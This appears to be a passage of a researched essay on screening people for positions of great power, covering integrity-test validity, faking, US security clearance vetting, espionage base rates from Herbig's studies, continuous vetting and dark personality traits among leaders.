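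Personality-based tests have a less obvious purpose. Their items cover things like dependability, thrill-seeking, hostility and trouble with authority. Examples might be "I often do things on the spur of the moment" or "I have usually got on well with my supervisors." In *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests*, Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (1992) suspect that both overt and personality-based tests largely measure conscientiousness, which means being careful, responsible and reliable.

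Sackett also describes a rarer type, called a conditional reasoning test, which looks like a test of logic. In one item, applicants read that American cars have become more reliable and choose the best explanation. One answer is that carmakers used to know less about building reliable cars. Another is that they used to build bad cars deliberately to sell more repair parts. People inclined towards misconduct are supposed to find hostile explanations like the second one more reasonable.

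### How well the tests predict misconduct

Psychologists have disagreed about the validity of integrity tests for more than thirty years. *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993), which Ones and colleagues wrote for a US defence centre that studies personnel security, made the tests respectable. It statistically combined the results of earlier studies, covering 665 correlations and more than 576,000 data points. Its headline result was a validity of 0.41 for predicting supervisors' later ratings of applicants' job performance. That figure rests on 23 of the 665 correlations and 6,674 people.

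The researchers adjusted the 0.41 estimate upwards, as they do with most figures in this field. Supervisors' ratings contain random error, which lowers their correlation with test scores. Employers also tend to hire applicants with better scores, so scores vary less among the employees researchers can study than among all applicants, which lowers the correlation further. Correcting for both effects is reasonable in principle, but the result depends on how large meta-analysts assume the effects to be.

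Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, repeated the meta-analysis with stricter standards, partly because much of the evidence was unpublished data from companies that sell the tests. They accepted 104 studies and found lower validity estimates throughout.

| What the tests were predicting | Ones and colleagues | Van Iddekinge and colleagues |
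|---|---|---|
| Job performance, all studies | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Misconduct, all studies | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Misconduct that people reported themselves | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Misconduct known from other sources | 0.32 | 0.15 (employers' records), 0.11 (other people's reports) |

In both meta-analyses, the tests predicted the misconduct people admitted much better than the misconduct others knew about. One plausible reason is that employers never discover most theft, so their records would correlate poorly even with a perfect test. Another is that the test scores and the admissions both come from questionnaires, and both depend on how willing people are to say unflattering things about themselves. Ones and colleagues found a corrected correlation of 0.99 between overt tests and employees' admissions of general misconduct. A correlation that high probably shows that the two questionnaires measure much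 the same thing, and is unlikely to mean that the tests foresee almost all misconduct.

For vetting, the lower figures are probably a better guide. The candidates who matter most are those who would do harm and conceal it, and a study that relies on admissions counts them as honest. Employers' records have a weakness too, since they mostly contain people careless enough to get caught.

Theft was harder to predict than misconduct in general. Ones and colleagues thought the most relevant studies were those that tested applicants and later looked for misconduct without relying on confessions. In those studies, overt tests had a validity of 0.39 for misconduct of all kinds, including lateness and absence, but only 0.13 for theft. They calculated that poor records of theft could not explain the whole difference, because correcting for even very unreliable records would raise the theft figure only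 to about 0.20.

Van Iddekinge and colleagues also found that validity for job performance was 0.27 in studies by test publishers and 0.12 in studies by other researchers. Publishers have a commercial reason to release favourable results, but they may also have better access to large employers and good data, so the gap does not prove that they distorted anything.

The publishers objected in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"* (2012), where Harris, Jones and colleagues argued that the new analysis had confirmed a meaningful link between the tests and misconduct, and that its more cautious conclusions came from its limited scope. Van Iddekinge and colleagues replied in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that only about 30% of the earlier studies they could obtain met their standards. They also showed how some of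 the excluded research could inflate the results. For example, studies that compared integrity tests with polygraph results gave corrected validities as high as 0.80. The polygraph is unreliable for screening, so agreement with it is weak evidence that a test predicts conduct.

In *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, Sackett and Schmitt (2012) tried to resolve the disagreement between two meta-analyses by comparing only studies that tested applicants, followed them over time and did not rely on self-reports. They concluded that the rules for excluding studies, the statistical corrections and chance were each unlikely to explain the disagreement. They could not find the cause because neither team had fully documented the figures it took from each study.

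A later correction lowered the more favourable estimate. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, noticed that meta-analysts had adjusted for employers' selective hiring in studies that did not need it. About 80% of studies in this field test people who already have the job, and in most of these the employer had not used the test to hire them. After removing the adjustments they saw no good basis for, they put the validity of integrity tests for job performance at 0.31 instead of 0.41. They also found that validity varies widely between settings and would be below 0.05 in about one in ten.

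The same calculations gave 0.38 for scored questionnaires about a person's life history and 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions. These figures suggest that past conduct can be at least as useful as an integrity test when employers collect information about it systematically. But the figures are for predicting job performance, not trustworthiness. *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix* (Berry, Lievens and colleagues, 2024) also examines integrity tests and five other methods as predictors of job performance.

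*Clusters of general counterproductive behavior and associated personality profiles* (2026) combines meta-analyses covering more than 1,200 studies and 850,000 people, and finds links between personality and misconduct both at work and elsewhere. These links make it hard to argue that character does not exist, but personality predicts misconduct only loosely. Boudreaux, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *Normal and Derailing Personality Predictors of Counterproductive Work Behaviors*, cite an estimate that five broad personality traits together explain about 19% of the differences between people in workplace misconduct. Their own study relied on 762 online workers' reports of their own behaviour, and three of the four researchers worked for a company that publishes personality tests.

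### What rejecting the lowest scorers achieves

An example can show what an employer would gain from a test with a validity of 0.15 or 0.40. Suppose that 10,000 people apply for jobs, that 5% of them would commit a serious offence if hired, and that the employer rejects the lowest-scoring fifth. Assume also that test scores and the tendency to offend both follow a bell curve, that the correlation between them equals the test's validity, and that the offenders are the 5% with the strongest tendency.

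| Validity | Offenders rejected (of 500) | Honest applicants rejected (of 9,500) | Offenders among the 8,000 hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (rejecting at random) | 100 | 1,900 | 400 (5.0%) |
| 0.15 | 148 | 1,852 | 352 (4.4%) |
| 0.40 | 246 | 1,754 | 254 (3.2%) |

With a validity of 0.40, the test catches about half of the offenders. With a validity of 0.15, it catches about 30%, and 93% of the people the employer rejects would have been honest. Rejecting people at random would catch 20% of the offenders.

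The test can still be worthwhile for a supermarket chain. Even at the lower validity, the chain would hire 48 fewer offenders than by choosing at random, and questionnaires are cheap. Sackett says that the case for integrity tests rests on this kind of comparison between whole workforces. The chain learns much less about any one applicant from a pass. At a validity of 0.15, a pass lowers the odds that the applicant would offend by about 12%, which makes it almost as informative as an ordinary interviewer's impression that someone is telling the truth. At 0.40, a pass lowers the odds by 38%.

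For a high office, suppose again that 1% of candidates would betray the trust and that the acceptable risk is 0.1%. Rejecting the lowest-scoring fifth would reduce the risk to 0.84% with the weaker test or 0.51% with the stronger one. A government could be far more selective than a supermarket. If it considered only the highest-scoring fifth, the stronger test would reduce the average risk to just under 0.1%. With the weaker test, which has a validity of 0.15, the risk would be about 0.29% even among the highest-scoring 1%.

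### Faking

The highest scorers may include the best liars, since an applicant can usually guess that it's wrong to agree with "Stealing is sometimes justified." Sackett reports that people substantially raise their scores on both overt and personality-based tests when researchers tell them to fake. But the tests keep some of their validity among real applicants, so faking cannot be common or successful enough to make the scores meaningless.

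That is reassuring for an employer who rejects only the lowest scorers, but much less so for one who hires only the highest. Suppose that 5% of candidates fake, and that faking raises their scores by one standard deviation, about enough to lift an average candidate into the top sixth. If the employer rejects the bottom fifth, fakers will make up about 6% of those who pass, compared with about 23% of the top 5% and more than a third of the top 1%. If the fakers are mostly people who would abuse the office, a stricter pass mark could therefore make the appointment more dangerous.

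One common countermeasure to faking is a forced-choice format. Applicants choose between statements that sound equally good, such as "I keep my promises" and "I stay calm under pressure", instead of rating how well each one describes them. This makes faking harder because they cannot claim every virtue at once, but the statements have to be equally attractive for the particular job. A candidate for a post with access to secrets may guess that the examiner cares more about promises than about calm. The format also makes candidates harder to compare, because simple scoring ranks a person's qualities against each other, not against other people's.

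Conditional reasoning tests resist faking better because their purpose is hidden. According to Sackett, people can fake them once they work out what the tests measure. Applicants for supermarket jobs might take a while to do that, but a candidate for a very powerful post could hire an expert to explain the test.

Researchers also add questions to detect participants who are not paying attention. Boudreaux and colleagues, for example, removed participants who agreed with too many items such as "My best friends are all astronauts." A careful liar will still answer these items correctly.

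### From petty theft to the abuse of power

Nearly all this research concerns everyday misconduct in ordinary jobs, such as stealing stock, arriving late or arguing with a colleague. The closest evidence on positions of power comes from police work. *Psychometric testing for recruitment and selection in the NSW Public Service*, a review by the Australia and New Zealand School of Government, describes integrity tests as especially useful for choosing law enforcement and customer service staff.

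Ones and colleagues found that integrity tests predicted misconduct unexpectedly well in complex jobs, with a validity of 0.68, against 0.43 in simple ones. They speculated that people in complex jobs have less supervision and so more chances to misbehave, which makes misconduct easier to measure. If so, this would be encouraging for those filling powerful posts, because people in such posts often have little supervision. But the figure for complex jobs comes from only 2,246 people, and most studies in the meta-analysis gave too little information about the jobs to be included in the comparison.

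No validation sample exists for the abuse of very great power. To create one, researchers would need to test people before they took office, keep the scores from influencing who was appointed, and then find out who abused their positions. Few people hold such power, and those who abuse it most successfully may control the records and courts that would expose them. Researchers could study lesser abuses instead, such as corruption among local officials, but they would have to assume that the same traits lead to both.

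That assumption is doubtful because someone can be disciplined, reliable and dangerous. Doris gives the example of a Nazi who cannot be bribed to spare Jews. He has integrity in the sense that he sticks to his principles, but those principles are monstrous. A test of conscientiousness might correctly predict that he would never steal from the till or miss a day's work. Tests for dark traits are meant to measure callousness and the wish to dominate more directly, but the evidence for them also comes mostly from studies of people with little power.

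A personality-based test could even penalize a quality that a powerful office requires. One test that Sackett describes treats trouble with authority as a sign of employee deviance. In an experiment by the psychologist Stanley Milgram, 65% of participants obeyed instructions to give an innocent person what they believed were electric shocks, up to the machine's highest level. People this obedient might do well on that part of the test, while an official who had once refused an unlawful order might do badly.

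## How often do people with security clearances betray their trust?

Security clearances provide the largest available record of how people behave after being vetted. The US government has vetted millions of people and then given them secrets, whereas psychologists have never tested a large group and followed its members into positions of great power. Having access to secrets is not the same as having power, although an official who sells the names of informants can get them killed.

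### From application to appeal

A candidate for a clearance needs a government agency or contractor to sponsor the application. The candidate fills in a questionnaire of more than 100 pages about past homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, arrests, drug use and mental health. Lying on the form is a crime. Most of the questions are about facts that somebody can check, as Levine recommends.

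Investigators compare the answers with police, court, credit and employment records. For a Top Secret clearance they also interview the candidate and people who know them. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does about 95% of this work, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

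An official called an adjudicator then judges the file against thirteen guidelines. They cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of information technology. Each guideline lists facts that count against a candidate and facts that lessen the concern. For example, large unpaid debts count against a candidate, but less so if illness caused them and the candidate is steadily paying them off.

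Under the guidelines, adjudicators make a "whole person" judgement. They consider how serious the conduct was, how long ago it happened, how old the candidate was, whether the candidate has changed, and whether somebody could use the conduct to pressure them. Any remaining doubt counts against the candidate. Considering the circumstances is sensible, since a bankruptcy can mean very different things for different people. But the judgement produces no score, so nobody can calculate its validity as they can for an integrity test.

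An agency that intends to refuse someone a clearance gives them its reasons in writing and lets them reply. A contractor's employee can also ask for a hearing before an administrative judge and then take the case to an appeal board. Outside bodies rarely reconsider whether a refusal was justified, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance.

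### Who holds a clearance

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the clearance system, counted 4,243,937 people eligible for access to classified information on October 1, 2019 (*Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations*, 2020). About 2.95 million of them had access. The other 1.29 million had passed the vetting but did not need access at the time. The total had been 5.1 million in 2013, before agencies reviewed who still needed a clearance, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Declined by 12% Last Year*.

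The same article reports that in 2014 the National Security Agency (NSA) refused 9.2% of clearances, the CIA 6.5% and the FBI 0.1%. The NSA's applicants were probably not 92 times as likely to be unfit as the FBI's, and ODNI warned that the rates may not be comparable because agencies report them differently. For instance, an agency that turns doubtful applicants away before making a formal decision would record very few refusals. ODNI blacked out the refusal rates in the published version of its 2019 report.

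### 209 Americans who spied

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. Most had been convicted, but Herbig also included people who fled, died or made a plea bargain if the evidence against them was clear. The study was for a Defense Department research centre, which compiled the cases from court records, news reports and other public sources. Herbig grouped the offenders by when their offences began.

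| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Main motive: money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Main motive: divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Main motive: disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Main motive: ingratiation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Main motive: coercion, thrills or recognition | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Volunteered (where known) | 34 of 67 | 47 of 74 | 39 of 66 |
| Held no clearance when they began | 12 | 21 | 29 |

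Divided loyalties means putting another country or cause before the United States, and ingratiation means wanting to please someone. Money was the most common main motive in all three periods, but divided loyalties was almost as common in the last. Coercion, such as blackmail, was the main motive for only five people, all of whom began spying before 1980.

These labels are rough, because researchers had to infer motives from public documents and from what spies said after their arrest. The label "money" can cover several motives. Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who passed two polygraph examinations while spying, later said that he wanted the money "because of what it said about me", which was that he was not a failure. A credit check can reveal debts but not a motive like this.

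In each period, at least half of the offenders volunteered. They made the first approach, so screening for contact with foreign agents would not have caught them before they began.

Many offenders had financial or personal problems at the time. A third of the 209 reportedly struggled with debt, and about one in ten had marital problems in the six months before they began. About as many had started an affair. The true proportions may be higher, because public sources often leave such details out. Herbig describes a common pattern in which a personal crisis builds over months until something small, such as one more bill from a divorce lawyer, pushes the person to act.

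In the group that began after 1990, 43% held no clearance. By a count of the cases Herbig lists, 11 of these 29 people passed on unclassified information, often as unregistered agents of a foreign government. Five passed on restricted but unclassified technology or information, and five relied on an accomplice with current or past access to secrets. Six used secrets they remembered or had kept from an earlier job. The share without clearances has risen partly because prosecutors now bring more cases over leaks, illegal exports and undeclared work for foreign governments, which Herbig counts alongside traditional spying.

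### A rate per million

Herbig's figures allow a rough estimate of how often people with clearances become spies. In the group that began between 1990 and 2015, 37 people held a clearance when they started. Those dates span 26 years, so the average was

37 / 26 ≈ 1.4 people a year.

Dividing by the number of people eligible in 2019 gives

1.4 / 4.24 million ≈ 0.34 per million a year,

or about one person in three million. The size of the cleared population has changed over time, but this makes little difference to the result. The rate would be 0.28 per million with the 2013 population, and 0.48 if only the people who had access in 2019 counted. Adding the six people who used secrets from an earlier job would raise the main estimate to 0.39.

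The record was worse in the 1980s, when fifty people with clearances began spying. That would be about 1.2 per million a year if as many people held clearances then as in 2019.

At 0.34 per million a year, about 3.4 people in a million would begin spying over ten years. That is about 1/300 of the 0.1% limit in the earlier example of a high office. But the known cases alone exceed the stricter limit of one in a million, which applies to an office where the harm from betrayal would be a million times the benefit of good service.

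Such a low rate also makes warning signs much less useful. Herbig and Wiskoff (2002), in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, found that 80% of known spies had shown at least one of the problems listed in the adjudicative guidelines. They warned that these problems cannot predict espionage by themselves, because they are common among people with clearances and espionage is rare. If 10% of people with clearances had trouble with debt, compared with a third of spies, the risk among those in debt would be more than three times the average, or about 1.1 per million a year. Taking away the clearances of all 424,000 of them would prevent about one known case every two years.

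### Does the low rate mean that vetting works?

The estimate includes only the betrayals that became public. Herbig and Wiskoff note that nobody can know how many other spies the government has identified but kept secret, or has never found. Cases can also take decades to become public. Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983, and she later worked as a lawyer for several US government agencies. The public did not learn of her case until 2013. If someone began spying in 2012 and their case took as long to emerge, it would not become public until the 2040s.

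This delay also casts doubt on one of Herbig's more encouraging findings. The proportion of offenders who spied for five years or more fell from 37% in the earliest group to 18% in the latest. That may mean the authorities now catch spies sooner, but the most successful recent spies may not have been discovered yet.

Still, reaching the 0.1% limit over ten years would require about 300 hidden spies for every known one, which seems unlikely. Some known cases may even make the danger look greater than it is. Of the 67 people in the latest group, 19 failed to pass on anything. Some offenders dealt only with FBI agents posing as foreign buyers, and might never have found a real one.

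Espionage is also only one way to betray a position of trust, and a count that included violence, fraud and the abuse of authority would give a higher rate. Aaron Alexis, a contractor's employee with a clearance, shot 12 people dead at the Washington Navy Yard in 2013. He is not among the 209 because he was not a spy. Herbig notes that he had passed repeated background investigations and had consulted medical and security staff about his mental health less than a month before the attack.

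Most people with clearances also have few opportunities to do serious damage, and many know nothing a foreign government would pay for. If opportunity matters, people with Top Secret clearances should spy more often than those with lower ones, even though investigators examine them more thoroughly. Herbig's and ODNI's figures fit that prediction.

| Clearance | Began spying, 1990–2015 | Eligible people, 2019 | Rate per million a year |
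|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | 26 | 1.38 million | 0.72 |
| Secret or Confidential | 11 | 2.86 million | 0.15 |

The known rate is about five times higher among people with Top Secret clearances, most likely because they have better secrets to sell and foreign intelligence services try harder to recruit them. The FBI may also watch them more closely, and so catch more of them. In either case, the low rate among people with lower clearances is poor evidence of how they would behave with more power.

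To learn how much vetting reduces spying, a government would have to give clearances to some of the people it had rejected and see how many became spies. No government is likely to try this. The offenders without clearances can't substitute for this group, because most of them never had official access to secrets.

Suppose that agencies refuse 5% of applicants. If those people would spy ten times as often as the ones who pass, accepting everyone would raise the rate of spying from 0.34 to about 0.49 per million a year. For the refusals to have cut the rate to a tenth, the rejected applicants would have to be about 180 times as likely to spy as everybody else. More plausibly, most of them had debts or a history of drug use and would never have spied.

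Background investigations probably also deter some would-be spies, as polygraph tests do. Deterrence may matter more than refusing clearances, but it leaves no record. Most people would not have become spies anyway, so the low rate of betrayal doesn't show whether vetting works very well or does almost nothing.

### Those who turned and those who came to spy

Herbig and Wiskoff concluded that very few people apply for a clearance intending to spy. Most of the spies who had clearances were loyal, or at least harmless, when they got them.

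Benjamin Bishop, a retired Army officer, was working for a contractor at a US military headquarters in Hawaii when he met a Chinese graduate student at a conference in 2011. He was 59 and she was 27. They became lovers, and she asked for help with her research. Bishop gave her classified information, including material about nuclear war plans and missile defences. He had to report his foreign contacts to keep his clearance, so he listed her under a masculine version of her name. The affair had not begun when Bishop first applied for his clearance, so an investigator could not have discovered it then.

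Kendall Myers, by contrast, was working for Cuba before he had a clearance. Cuban intelligence recruited him and his wife, Gwendolyn, in the late 1970s and told him to look for a job in Washington with access to secrets. He joined the State Department as an analyst in 1985 and eventually held a Top Secret clearance. Myers memorised documents or took notes, and Gwendolyn, who never had a clearance, typed them up. She sometimes delivered papers to a Cuban agent by swapping shopping carts in a supermarket. The FBI arrested the couple in 2009, after about 30 years of spying.

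An initial investigation ought to catch someone like Myers. According to Herbig, the couple had grown marijuana in their basement and travelled illegally to Cuba, and they admired the Cuban revolution. All of this bears on the guidelines. But they took no money, so there was no unexplained wealth to find. Myers also came from a rich family, had gone to exclusive schools, and was a great-grandson of Alexander Graham Bell. An investigator might have found that background reassuring.

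Cuba also helped Velazquez prepare for her career in government. In 1984 she recruited a fellow student, Ana Montes, who later became a Defense Intelligence Agency analyst and passed a polygraph examination while spying. The two women secretly travelled to Cuba the next year for training, which included practice polygraph examinations. A foreign service that plans this far ahead can prepare its recruits for the tests meant to expose them.

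Vetting sometimes stops people who plan to spy. Edward Buchanan, a student in Air Force training, offered to sell secrets to the East Germans and the Soviets before he had access to any. He planned to start spying as soon as his Top Secret clearance came through, but the Air Force caught him first. Chinese intelligence officers paid Glenn Shriver, a young American, to apply to the CIA, but he never got in. He later pleaded guilty to conspiring to pass secrets to China.

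Periodic reviews, which were meant to catch changes in people after they received clearances, have a poor record against spies. Herbig and Wiskoff found at least six people who were rescreened while spying and kept their clearances. They recommended spending more effort on people who already have clearances, but noted that vetting is not designed to detect espionage in progress. Surveillance and tips account for roughly three-fifths of the known ways authorities caught the spies in Herbig's study.

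### Nuclear weapons and anthrax

The US armed forces watch people who work with nuclear weapons more closely than most people with clearances. Under the Personnel Reliability Program, a commander must certify that each person is fit for the work, after a review of their medical and service records. Supervisors and medical staff must then report any sign that the person has become unreliable, and the commander can remove them at any time.

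Removals used to be common. In the mid-1970s the programme covered a little under 120,000 people, and commanders removed about 5,000 of them each year, or slightly over 4%. The reasons included drug and alcohol abuse, negligence, mental illness and a bad attitude towards authority. If that rate had held, commanders would have removed about 19% of new entrants within five years of their first screening.

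Very few of the people commanders removed would have stolen or misused a weapon. The military had widespread drug problems in the 1970s, and the programme deliberately removes people on modest evidence. Even so, the figures are a useful contrast with the tiny number of known spies. Officials who wait for proof of betrayal will find almost none, but if they look for unreliability they will find it in thousands of people who recently passed a test. Besides this screening, the armed forces forbid anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon.

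Nobody acted on such signs in the case of Bruce Ivins. In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to journalists and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Ivins, a microbiologist who had spent two decades at an Army laboratory in Maryland, had sent the letters alone. He killed himself in July 2008, when prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

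A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later examined his medical records with a court's permission. Its report, made public in 2011, concluded that Ivins had a long history of mental illness and criminal behaviour when the Army hired him in 1980. He had broken into a sorority house and stolen a fellow scientist's laboratory notebook. The panel thought this history would have disqualified him from a clearance if the Army had known about it. Ivins had given officials permission to see his medical records, and his answers on health forms gave them reasons to look, but they did not follow up properly.

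The panel also supported the FBI's conclusion that Ivins was guilty. But a National Academy of Sciences committee reported in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax in the letters came from. GAO criticised the FBI's genetic testing in 2014, and some of Ivins's former colleagues never accepted that he was guilty.

The panel's criticism of the Army does not depend on whether Ivins was guilty, since he probably should not have had access to anthrax either way. But hindsight makes old warning signs look clearer than they were. The experts read his file knowing that the FBI had accused him of murder, while an official reading it in 1980 would have seen one troubled scientist among many. Most people with a mental illness are harmless, and punishing employees who seek treatment would encourage them to hide their problems. The current guidelines therefore tell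 adjudicators not to hold counselling alone against anyone.

### From occasional reviews to constant checks

Until recently, people with clearances went through a new investigation every five or ten years. Someone could run up ruinous debts or commit a crime just after one review and not face another for years. Continuous vetting now uses automated checks of criminal, financial, travel and other records, which produce an alert when something relevant appears.

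DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council, which directs vetting reform across the government, reported that 78% of the people the reform is meant to cover had been enrolled in continuous vetting. Those in national security positions were already enrolled by the end of 2025, according to the council's *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR*, so most of the remaining work concerns less sensitive jobs. The council expects to finish in September 2028. About 948,000 of the people already enrolled work for contractors, according to Jamison's *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (2026).

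Jamison writes that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 of the system's alerts in a single quarter, and took an average of 13 days to review them. It rated 92% as low risk, 6% as medium and 2% as high. That is at least 10,000 high-risk alerts a quarter, or about 40,000 a year at that pace. In Herbig's latest period, only about 1.4 people with clearances in the whole government are known to have begun spying each year. If all of them worked at Homeland Security and each set off one high-risk alert, roughly one such alert in 28,000 would concern a new spy.

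Most alerts are not meant to find spies, but one about drunk driving or an unpaid loan may lead a manager to offer help, or to move someone out of a sensitive job before a crisis gets worse. The volume of alerts also causes delays. A contractor's representative told a government advisory committee that unresolved alerts had kept employees from moving to new positions. The Performance Accountability Council says that following up alerts has added to DCSA's backlog of investigations, which rose from 101,000 to 121,000 in one quarter. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* that DCSA is also experimenting with artificial intelligence that makes very small decisions and passes them to a person.

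Continuous vetting can only find changes that leave a record. It would probably have detected a sudden bankruptcy sooner than the old reviews did, but it would have been much less likely to detect Bishop's love affair or Myers's admiration for Fidel Castro. In Herbig's latest group, 34 of the 50 people for whom payment is known received nothing, so they had no suspicious income for a financial check to find.

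It is also hard to tell how well the new system works, because the government's figures are unreliable. GAO examined 305 statistics from seven agencies' clearance programmes for one quarter of 2024, and found that 39% were inaccurate and another 24% were incomplete. It found problems with 86% of those on continuous vetting. Inspectors general, who investigate government departments from within, had already found inaccurate reporting at the State Department in 2021 and at several intelligence organisations in 2023.

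These audits mostly concern how long vetting takes and how many cases agencies handle, so they do not show that agencies are clearing the wrong people. But GAO put the clearance process on its list of high-risk government programmes in 2018 partly because there were no measures of investigation quality. *GAO Urges ODNI Action on Personnel Vetting, Intelligence Challenges* (Jamison, 2026) reports that by July 2026 ODNI had carried out only one of the 14 recommendations that GAO had prioritised the year before. The Performance Accountability Council itself rated the reform's progress on managing risk as "poor", and blamed delays in improving continuous vetting.

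Agencies may also find a problem and leave the person in place. *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns* (Newhouse, 2026) describes the findings of a September 2026 report by the inspector general for Homeland Security. The department disputed the report and said it was wrong to suggest that these employees had held national security positions for years without proper vetting.

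## Do dangerous people seek power, and can they be screened out?

Vetting can only choose among the people who come forward. If dangerous people want power more than others do, they will be more common among candidates for a powerful post than in the general population. Ruthless people may also win more of the contests that lead to the top.

Bayes' rule shows how large this selection effect could be. Suppose 1% of the people qualified for an office would abuse it, and they are k times as likely as the others to apply. The odds that an applicant would abuse the office are then k times the odds for the whole qualified group. If k is 5, about 4.8% of applicants would abuse it. If k is 1/5, because the office offers little that such people want, about 0.2% would. Passing the cashier test in the earlier example lowers the odds by a factor of 4.5, so a k of 5 would cancel the test's benefit.

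### Who wants to work for the government?

Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2018), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, compared the honesty of Danish students who did and did not want government jobs. They tested 862 students of law, economics and political science, the subjects from which Denmark draws most of its senior officials. In each of 40 rounds, a student silently picked a number from 1 to 6, watched a computer roll a die, and then reported the number they had picked. A match won them about $0.33. Nobody could prove that a student had lied, but an honest student would match the die about one time in six, or 6.7 times in 40 rounds. The researchers could therefore estimate how often each student cheated:

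cheat rate = 6/5 × (matches / 40 − 1/6).

A student who reported 20 matches, for example, would have an estimated cheat rate of 40%. About 14% to 17% of the students hardly cheated at all, and 17% to 23% cheated almost every time. Students who ranked public administration among their top two career choices cheated 36% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest.

Hanna and Wang, two economists, had earlier used the same method with university students in India and found the opposite. Students who cheated more were more likely to want government jobs. Barfort and colleagues also cite a study of Indonesian students that found no link between taking part in bribery in a game and wanting to work in the public sector.

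The most likely explanation is that the jobs offer different rewards. Danish government jobs pay less than private ones, so they appeal little to people who mainly want money. Danish officials have serious opportunities for corruption but rarely take them. In the Danish study, students who cared most about pay cheated more, and students who gave more to charity cheated less. These two differences accounted for about 30% of the link between honesty and wanting a government job. When the researchers asked students to choose between jobs at various hypothetical salaries, higher government pay attracted more of the dishonest students. This complicates the common advice to pay officials well so that they have less need for bribes.

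These were students stating preferences and cheating for pocket money, and only 29% of those invited completed the survey. But the contrast between Denmark and India suggests that k depends heavily on the office. The power to shut down a company's AI system could be worth billions of dollars to its competitors, so a post with that power would attract corrupt people unless bribes were hard to hide.

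*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) covers more than 200,000 candidates for local and national office in Sweden, both winners and losers. For men born between 1951 and 1980, it uses scores from tests that the armed forces gave almost all of them at 18, including a written test of cognitive ability and a psychologist's rating of leadership. Mayors scored about 0.7 standard deviations above the average man on both. Scores rose with each step from unelected candidate to councillor to mayor, and members of parliament had the highest cognitive scores of all. Politicians also scored much higher than their brothers, so family privilege explains only a small part of the difference.

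Competition for power can therefore favour good qualities. But neither score measures honesty, and a talented official who abuses their office is more dangerous than an inept one.

### Do dark traits help people rise?

Psychologists usually measure dark traits with questionnaires. People rate how strongly they agree with statements such as "I can talk almost anyone into anything" or "I deserve more admiration than I get." Scores fall on a continuous scale, and most people have at least mild dark tendencies. Someone who scores high on one dark trait also tends to score high on the others, so some researchers combine the traits into a single "Dark Factor".

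Many researchers assess psychopathy with a 20-item checklist that an examiner fills in after interviewing the person and reviewing their records. Some items concern cruelty, manipulation and lack of guilt, while others concern impulsiveness, angry outbursts and a lack of realistic goals. Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* that someone who is cruel and manipulative but not impulsive is probably more dangerous than someone who is all three. The checklist would give the impulsive person the higher score.

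Landay, Harms and Crede (2019) combined 92 samples in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* to test whether people with psychopathic tendencies are more likely to become leaders. They found a weak positive correlation, which held for men but was close to zero for women. People with these tendencies were also slightly less effective as leaders. Iowa State University (2018), where one of the researchers worked, reported that headlines claiming one in five chief executives is a psychopath had prompted the study, and that the team found such claims overblown.

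The results for the other dark traits are mixed. *Narcissism and Leadership*, another meta-analysis, found that narcissists are more likely to become leaders, which their extraversion can explain, but are neither better nor worse at leading. *Massive psychology study reveals disturbing truths about Machiavellian leaders* (Dolan, 2025) describes a meta-analysis of 163 samples and 510,925 people, which found that organisations don't consistently promote Machiavellians or hold them back.

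Even a weak correlation between a dark trait and success in gaining power can make extreme levels of the trait more common among the most powerful people. Suppose both follow a bell curve and the correlation is 0.1. About 2.3% of the most successful one in a thousand people would then be in the top 1% for the trait, or 4.6% if the correlation were 0.2. The great majority would still not be unusually callous or manipulative, but anyone vetting them would have to start from a base rate two to five times that of the general population.

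Most of this research comes from ordinary workplaces. *When and Which Dark Traits Shine?*, a review of it, notes that most studies are one-time surveys in which people describe themselves. Such surveys cannot show whether leaders had these traits before they were promoted or whether power changed them.

The people who choose leaders may be part of the problem. In *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad*, people higher in psychopathy had held more leadership positions, but their peers were no more likely to see them as informal leaders. Perhaps such people impress appointment panels more than they impress their colleagues. Durham University's *Professor Susanne Braun explores the dark side of leadership* (2026) likewise suggests that dark traits help people advance by making them appear confident and decisive.

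### The case for a test that nobody can fake

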